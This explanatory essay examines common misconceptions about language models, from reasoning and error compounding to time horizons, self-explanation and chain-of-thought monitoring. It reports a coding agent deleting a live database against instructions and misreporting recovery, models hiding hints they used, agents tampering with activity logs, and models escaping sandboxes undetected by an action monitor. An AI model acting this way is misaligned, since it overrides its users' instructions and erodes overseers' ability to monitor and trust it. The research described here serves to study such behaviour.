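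Backtracking helps because later attempts can use the results of earlier ones. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem. GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Voting over sixteen GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, even though together they used more than 11,000 tokens. Each separate sample starts from nothing and may well repeat a mistake that a chain of thought can correct halfway through.

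"Search" seems a fair name for this behavior, and DeepSeek itself writes of "in-context search abilities". But people are wrong to infer from the name that the model has the guarantees of a search algorithm. A tree search records its branches and returns to the best one by rule. In a chain of thought, the same sampling process that made an error also has to produce the sentence that points it out, and sometimes it doesn't. DeepSeek reports that R1 could become trapped in a wrong line of reasoning. A long "thinking" phase therefore doesn't guarantee that the system considered the obvious alternative, let alone rejected it for a good reason.

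### Having learned the results of a search

Even without any backtracking, a model can give an answer that looks like the product of careful comparison. Beren Millidge explains how in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*. Direct optimization works out the best response to a new situation on the spot, as a chess program does when it examines moves. Amortized optimization does the expensive work beforehand, by training a network on many situations and good responses to them. The network then maps a new situation straight to a response, and the cost of training is spread over all its later uses. In a simplified notation, with situation x, action a and score U, a direct optimizer calculates

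a = argmax U(x, a)

each time it acts. An amortized one adjusts its weights θ during training so that f_θ(x) comes close to good actions on past examples, and afterwards only calculates f_θ(x).

One of Millidge's readers gave an example that fits language models well, in which a model that scores answers can be used in two ways. Best-of-n generates many answers to each new question and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning can use the same scoring model during training, after which a single answer tends to score well and there is no need to compare several.

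AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network learns to predict which moves the search will favor, and the search uses the network to choose which moves to examine. In habryka and dxu's *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu suggests that the network must therefore do something like looking past the next move, although it outputs only probabilities for that move. The network still plays much better with the search than without it.

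This leaves open whether a language model runs a small search inside the network. Millidge thinks current designs make a powerful search difficult, because each token gets a fixed number of calculation steps and the network can't try one branch and then go back to try another. Readers objected that nobody knows what such a search would require. The rhyme experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku hints at a small search, since features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the line. Considering two candidates at once is an ingredient of search, but a chess program considers thousands. Millidge also grants that a chain of thought adds a basic form of planning.

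### Search around the model

In some systems, surrounding software does the searching and the model only supplies candidates. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a computer program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The better versions go into the prompts for the next round, which improves the stock of programs but not the models.

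*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "refinement loop" as the defining theme of the 2025 competition. The loop improves a program for one task, which avoids a weakness Chollet had seen in o3. A chain of thought is written in ordinary language, so only another model can judge it, and that model may be wrong. A program can instead be run on the example grids to check whether it reproduces them. The system still depends on the quality of this test, because the search may find a program that passes by hard-coding the answers.

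Ordinary products have also used parallel attempts. Lambert cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, ran several attempts and chose the most common answer. In his Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026), Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, presents best-of-n and voting as ways around the delay of long chains of thought. A chain is serial, so doubling its length roughly doubles the wait, whereas attempts can run side by side. Parallel attempts use computation less efficiently, though, and Brown notes that voting stops helping before 100 samples. Some current systems instead divide work among several agents and run for days or weeks. Whether an answer came from a search depends on the product and the setting, and readers can't tell from the text of the answer.

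### One answer is one draw

The opposite mistake is to treat a single answer as the model's settled view, as if the model had already compared it with other possible answers. For example, a commentator might ask a chatbot a question once and then report what the model "believes" or cannot do.

DeepSeek's figures for R1 show how much a second attempt can change the result. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and R1 got 79.8% right in an average attempt. Over 64 attempts, it solved 90.0% at least once, which is 27 questions. Even on those 27, a single attempt failed about 11% of the time. Choosing the most common answer to each question gave 26 right answers, so on one question R1 found the right answer at least once but gave some wrong answer more often.

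Questions of opinion have no correct answer to check against, but one can still ask them repeatedly in fresh chats and count how often each answer appears. A few repetitions are weak evidence. A model that gives a certain answer 60% of the time will give it three times in a row in about 22% of trials, and someone who stopped after those three would think the model always gives that answer.

Published scores also need careful reading. In OpenAI's first charts for o1, the solid part of each bar showed accuracy in one attempt, and the shaded part showed the result of a vote among 64 attempts. Lambert observed that people commonly missed the difference. Anyone who took the top of the shaded bar for o1's usual accuracy was overestimating how often a single attempt was correct.

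## The claims that errors must multiply and output must be average

People often make two arguments that predicting text limits what language models can do. According to the first, small errors pile up token by token until any long answer fails. According to the second, a model trained on everyone's writing can only produce an average of it.

### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, set out the first argument in a Twitter thread in 2023. A Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), reproduces it. "Autoregressive" means that the model generates each token from the ones before it. If e is the probability that a token leaves the "tree" of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

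(1 − e)^n

With e = 1% and n = 500, about a page of text, the chance of a correct answer is 0.7%. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) calculates that at that error rate the chance falls to one half after about 70 tokens, and that an error rate of 0.1% only extends this to about 700. LeCun agrees that training can make e smaller, but says that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely" while models remain autoregressive.

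The formula holds if errors are independent, occur at a constant rate and cannot be undone. LeCun himself told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The assumption fails, for instance, when a model knows some subjects much better than others. If a model makes no errors on half of the questions people ask and gets 2% of tokens wrong on the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but about half of its 500-token answers are correct.

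The assumption that every token has the same error rate matters less than it seems. If 10 tokens in a 500-token text each have a 5% chance of error and the other 490 are safe, the chance of success is 60%. Spreading the same risk evenly over all 500 gives 61%. For the formula not to apply, the error rate would have to fall as the text gets longer.

Recovery makes the largest difference. If the model later corrects 95% of its errors, only 0.05% of tokens do lasting damage, and the 500-token text succeeds about 78% of the time. LeCun could fairly reply that recovery only makes e smaller, and that at 10,000 tokens the chance of success is back to 0.7%. But a system can stop errors from accumulating if it reliably tests each part of its work and redoes any part that fails before going on.

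A reasoning model can write a wrong step, then "wait", then the right step, and still reach a correct answer. In LeCun's sense, that wrong step never left the tree of correct answers. Errors in this sense are unrecoverable by definition, but their rate, e, is far lower than the rate of visible mistakes, and nobody knows its value.

### A separate flaw in training

LeCun's argument assumes that training has produced a model that predicts nearly every token well. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that such a model may have learned a good plan and only make mistakes while carrying it out, so software that checks and backtracks could correct them. They were more worried about tasks on which next-token training never produces an accurate predictor.

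The example is a map shaped like a star, with several paths leading out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the starting point at the center and a goal at the end of one path. It has to write out the path from the center to the goal. This is easy to do by starting at the goal and working backward.

During training, however, the model is always given the correct path so far. To predict the fourth point, it only has to find the link from the third. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works at every step except the first one away from the center, where the right choice depends on where each path ends. Because the cheat already predicts the later points, training on them no longer teaches the model to look ahead.

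Without being given the correct path, such a model can only guess the first step and then follow the path it picked without error. With five paths, it would be right about a fifth of the time, however long the paths are. Both a transformer and Mamba, a network with a different design, failed this way, even on new maps of the kind they had trained on. Training the models to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings.

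This is a better reason than LeCun's formula to suspect that next-token training produces poor planners, but it doesn't establish a general limit on planning either. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, so it can't rely on being shown part of the correct answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku also learned to pick a rhyme in advance, even though in pretraining it always predicted the next token from the real preceding text.

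### How long a task agents can finish

If errors multiply, agents should do worse on longer tasks, and they do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how agents perform on software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not the agent's working time. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually spends much less than two hours on a two-hour task.

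Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Even if LeCun's formula were right, a twelvefold gain in a year would mean that the per-token error rate e had fallen to about a twelfth of its earlier value, so the formula would not much limit the length of tasks that models can complete.

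By then METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. METR's June estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number robust.

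In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which measured models on much longer and more open-ended tasks than earlier rounds. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

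The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR estimates human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

Results in ordinary work can also be much worse. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons at 80% success and finds that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply, and 41 times as long as Google's. An 80% threshold is demanding in an office, though, because no agent will reach it at any task length if more than a fifth of requests are unclear or impossible.

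### Whether the failure rate is constant

The best evidence for LeCun's argument came from an analysis of METR's early data. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. On this model, the 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

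The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and METR had measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. The model resembles LeCun's formula, but measures length in minutes instead of tokens.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that used a more flexible curve. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

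S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, a gap that makes a large difference at task lengths away from the 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
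| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Newer figures from OpenAI also show success falling more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's researchers use coding agents. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The second group of tasks is twice as long, so a constant failure rate would predict about 0.46², or 21%. In March, the agents had finished 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, for which a constant rate would predict about 5%.

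The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of how likely an AI is to fail at it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

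Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind cannot show that agents grow more reliable as they work. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately the easy ones. The average failure rate can therefore fall with length even if the rate within every task is constant or rising, just as a model that knows half its subjects perfectly does better than the formula predicts without ever correcting a mistake. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

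METR reports that when GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks close to its horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao notes that in METR's data as a whole, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Many failures therefore come from tasks that the agent can't do at all, rather than from a small chance of error at every step.

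Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, using tasks whose steps a program could check. When the task was twice as long, the models did worse even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. Long tasks can thus be harder than the formula allows, because a model may get a step wrong in a long task that it gets right in a short one. Present evidence does not show whether an agent's failure rate typically rises or falls during a task.

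### The average of the internet

The second argument often appears as a slogan, such as one Lin quotes, that models are "the average of the internet, edited for tone". The argument is based on the fact that pretraining pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training text.

The word frequencies a language model learns depend on the context, so a model that continues a legal brief will write like a brief rather than like the internet as a whole. Sampling also picks one possibility rather than averaging them. If half of the recipes for a dish use butter and half use oil, a well-trained model will write about half of its recipes with butter and half with oil.

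A more serious version of the claim is that an imitator can't be better than the people it imitates. This is roughly right for a base model sampled at temperature 1. A model that perfectly matched the moves of a group of chess players would play about as well as they do.

Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small transformers on records of online games, excluding players above a rating cap. Models trained with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when the temperature was close to zero, so that the model nearly always played its most probable move.

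Low temperature works here like a vote. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among three blunders. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and 99.7% of the time at temperature 0.1, with no new information about chess. The vote fails when most players make the same mistake, because the model then makes it nearly every time. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in its training games.

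A rating of 1500 is still well within ordinary human ability, and the models were far weaker than many players outside their training data. The study refutes the general claim that imitation cannot exceed its source, but it is little evidence of how far a model can surpass that source.

### Proofs that nobody had written

AI has now solved several famous open problems, and it can't have copied the proofs because none existed. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the result settled two other central conjectures of analysis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

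On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that answers the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that the paper settles the question in the negative with a counterexample. On the same day Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, which a team of AI agents had found under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

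Imitation alone did not produce these proofs, since developers added reinforcement learning and, in some cases, teams of agents. Someone who holds that models are average could therefore limit the claim to base models, but few people use those. Their argument is more persuasive for work that no program can check. Lin notes that systems guided by an evaluator are strongest when explicit criteria exist. AlphaEvolve, the program-improving system described earlier, matched the best known solution on most of 67 mathematical problems and beat it on several. METR's staff had no such criteria for a good evaluation of AI, and the models produced nothing useful on that task.

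Long proofs are also hard to reconcile with LeCun's formula, because a single false step can ruin one. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. According to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, dozens of agents completed the work in 24 days. With a constant rate of uncorrected errors, a text that long would almost certainly contain some unless the rate were tiny. But a proof checker rejects faulty steps, so the agents can repair them.

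### Why AI-assisted writing grows more alike

The claim that output must be average is closest to true when many people use the same model. Lin cites a study in which readers rated individual stories written with a model's help as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Good suggestions help each writer, but they all come from the same distribution.

The effect depends on the temperature. If the three tokens in the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, were three plot ideas, the chance that two writers receive the same idea would be 39% at temperature 2, 51% at temperature 1 and 77% at temperature 0.5. Each figure is the sum of the squared probabilities of the three ideas.

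Lin blames bland output on cautious product settings and on post-training that favors generic phrasing, and recommends varying the prompt and the settings. This is sound advice for researchers but helps ordinary users less, because most never see the settings.

How people use the output matters too. For one exhibition, Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL·E and showed about 20. Lin also cites a study of more than 4 million artworks in which the average novelty of AI-assisted work declined, while the most novel pieces by creators who explored widely became more novel.

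A low temperature can both make a model's stories more alike and improve its chess. It can remove blunders in chess because some moves are better than others. A story has no single best continuation, so a low temperature mostly removes variety.

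## The claim that a model can tell us why it gave an answer

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who had told it to make no more changes without permission. Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its replies. It wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database, and that the data could not be restored. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent, when pushed, "admitted" it had panicked. Analytics India Magazine reported as fact that the data could not be restored, adding that the AI's own logs confirmed this.

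But Lemkin did get the data back. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that the AI Incident Database quotes. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent had therefore reported its action correctly but was wrong that a rollback wouldn't work, and nobody could check its claim that it had panicked.

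A month later Elon Musk's social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, its built-in chatbot, and users asked Grok why. One reply blamed Grok's statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Other replies, collected by NDTV (2025), cited X's conduct policy or denied that Grok had been suspended and called the screenshot a fake. A reporter who asked only once would have seen just one plausible story. An AFP report, *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, noted the contradictions but still described Grok as lashing out at Musk for censoring it. Gizmodo (2025) was more skeptical and treated the conflicting stories as a sign that the chatbot was unreliable. Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that even Grok didn't know the reason, according to *Why Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Was Suspended On X?* (Amin, 2025).

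The blog AI Weirdness complains that some people, even journalists, ask chatbots why they did something and treat the answer as meaningful. In one example, ChatGPT was told that it had advised a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. It apologized, although it had never given that advice.

### Where an explanation comes from

When a user asks "Why did you do that?", the model generates a reply in the same loop it uses for any other question, and no step in that loop looks up a record of the earlier calculation. The training text contains many explanations that people have given for their mistakes, so a model that has deleted a database may say "I panicked" because a person who had done the same would be likely to say it.

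Some of these questions are about things outside the model. X decided to suspend Grok, so Grok could not have found the reason by examining its own processing. Whether Replit's product could restore a database also depended on software outside the model. A model can answer such questions correctly only if the information is in its context or its weights, or if it can use a tool to find out.

Questions about the model's own earlier answer are harder to judge. While that answer is still in the context, attention lets the network use what it calculates there, so we can't rule out that the model has access to how it produced the answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether its explanations use that access.

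A model's explanation can also be useful when it doesn't describe what caused the answer. If a chatbot recommends a contract clause and gives reasons, a lawyer can check whether those reasons are good without knowing what produced the recommendation. But it is a mistake to treat the reasons as evidence of what influenced the model. If a model assesses an applicant and its reasons don't mention the applicant's name, for example, that doesn't prove it ignored the name.

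### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In its work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic compared the model's explanation with its internal workings. It traced how the model calculated 36 + 59 without writing out any steps and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum roughly, while the other worked out the last digit exactly, using the kind of small lookup table described earlier. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

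When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, which adds the ones and carries the 1. This explanation correctly shows that the sum is 95, but it doesn't describe the calculation that the researchers found. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide.

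People can't describe how their brains add numbers either, but that is a reason to be cautious about their explanations too, and it doesn't make Claude's more accurate. The addition study is one example from a small model, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation.

Some of what a model writes about itself does depend on its internal state. Anthropic found that Claude declines by default to answer factual questions about people, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the invented Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude said that Batkin plays chess. Claude's statement that it doesn't know something therefore depends on an internal signal, but that signal can be wrong when Claude recognizes a name and doesn't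 know the facts.

### Whether models mention the hints they use

Claude explained its addition after giving the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it ought to be better evidence of why the model gave that answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer, and they often test this with hints.

They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option and calculate

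acknowledgment rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted option

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and information in metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026). The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space was not the reason for the omissions. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

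Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the runs with a hint, or about 29%. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ran a similar test that also included models without reasoning training.

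| Study | Model | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues at Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues at Anthropic | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |

R1 appears twice with quite different rates, so the measured rate depends heavily on the test. It also depends on who or what does the grading. Young reports that three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. It is safer to conclude that reasoning models acknowledge hints much more often than other models, and that many still fail to mention them in a large share of cases. In Young's study, a model's family and training method predicted its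 rate better than its size did.

Users may see even less than these rates imply. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. Final answers may also omit it simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer would usually not learn that a hint had affected it.

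*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. Its experiments use three small models and hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a letter. It also warns that a model may mention a hint that played no part in its reasoning, so checking for certain words can mislead in both directions. The objection has some merit, since any readable account of billions of calculations has to omit nearly all of them. But if the account omits the hint, a reader can't learn from it whether the professor's opinion swayed the answer.

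### Detecting an injected concept

To find out whether a model can ever report on its own internal state, a researcher has to know what that state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by putting something there. For a given word w, Lindsey recorded the network's activity after the prompt "Tell me about w" and subtracted the average activity for other words:

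v_w = a(w) − average of a(other words)

The result is a list of numbers that represents the concept. Lindsey then added a multiple of this list to the network's activity h at one layer, so that h became h + s × v_w, while the model answered a question about whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept word, and named the right concept. Without the requirement on order, the model could have inferred the injection from its own text, for example after repeatedly writing about bread.

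Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when concepts were injected at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting concepts while the model answered unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make it answer yes more often, so the injections were not simply pushing it toward agreement.

In this artificial setting, a yes from Opus 4.1 was good evidence of an injection, but a no was only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials had an injection and every failure was a denial, a denial would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%. One denial, after an injection of "ocean", read "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

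Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on why a model gave an answer. The researchers forced an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into its activity before the forced word, it accepted the word as intended. The model's account of its intention therefore drew on its earlier internal state, but the account was false in this case because the researchers had put the word there.

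Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail and that the mechanism could be shallow and narrow. The experiment could verify only whether a model detected an injected concept and named it correctly. The replies also described how the injected thoughts felt, but nothing in the experiment supports those descriptions or models' claims to have wishes and fears.

Later work suggests that what a model reports about itself depends a good deal on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default the model denied that anything had been injected, although the network showed internal signs of detection that faded in the last layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms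 increased by only 0.6 percentage points.

The model was worse at naming the concept. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and the model's answers gave only 1.05 bits of information about which concept had been injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, another paper from 2026, concludes that models can detect an injection without reliably identifying its content. One of Lindsey's results also suggests that a model may detect something odd and then guess what it is, since Opus 4.1 still reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials when the injected patterns were random and had no known meaning.

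### Why written reasoning is more than show

It is also a mistake to conclude from the hint experiments, as some people do, that a chain of thought is written only to look like reasoning while the actual reasoning happens elsewhere. The design of the network shows why this is wrong.

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only results from the layers before it. A network with 100 layers can therefore carry out at most about 100 operations in sequence before it has to output a token. Attention lets it use results from earlier positions, but those results also move only from lower layers to higher ones. In the standard design, results from the last layer can get back to the first only through the token the model has just written. If a problem takes 1,000 operations in sequence, and the network has learned no shortcut, some intermediate results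 have to pass through the text.

A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question within a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps, so its written reasoning can omit the hint without hurting its performance. Hint tests thus examine the cases in which omission is easiest, and we can infer little from their rates about a long proof or a program that takes hours to write.

Anthropic's tracing found that Claude's written steps sometimes matched its computation and sometimes didn't. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as its written steps implied. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily compute, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the result, it sometimes worked backward and wrote steps that would lead there. In older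 experiments that Young describes, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

An unfaithful chain of thought can also be informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they grant that this will miss some cases. A monitor can notice a plan to cheat written in plain English without a complete account of the model's computation. But the text a model uses to reason may not mean what it appears to mean, and Young cites research in which models encoded reasoning in innocent-looking text.

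### Harder problems without written steps

The argument from the network's design offers less protection for monitoring as models become able to do more before they have to write something down, and this ability has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

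The Chinese news account *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems of about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and put the model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had previously forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

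Part of the reason appears to be better pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to the network's design also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" transformer. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, so it can do more operations in sequence before writing.

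Models have also gained some control over what their reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found little such control in the leading models of the time. In AISI's tests, recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Neither study shows how often models withhold reasoning in ordinary use, because AISI's tests used explicit instructions and Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do.

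Models seem to adjust to being watched. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. Yet when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself, which suggests that it was not written for show.

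Monitoring only a model's actions cannot fully replace reading what it writes. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior takes long reasoning.

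Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought C for being informative about the model's output Y. The measure is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is what remains of it once one has read the chain. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning was still intact. But a chain can predict an answer without revealing its cause. A model that follows a professor's hint and writes a fluent argument for option B has made its answer easy to predict, and the reader still doesn't know about the professor.

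## The claims that safety training is a filter and that chats retrain the model

Many people picture safety training as a filter or mask over a model that stays the same underneath. When a chatbot refuses a request, they assume the real model would have answered if nothing had held it back. Some think this hidden model is neutral and the company has censored it, while others think it is alien and the company has made it look friendly.

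People also misjudge when a model changes. Some users think a chatbot learns from each conversation as it happens, while others think it keeps nothing. These mistakes all come from confusing the model's weights with the product around them.

### The shoggoth

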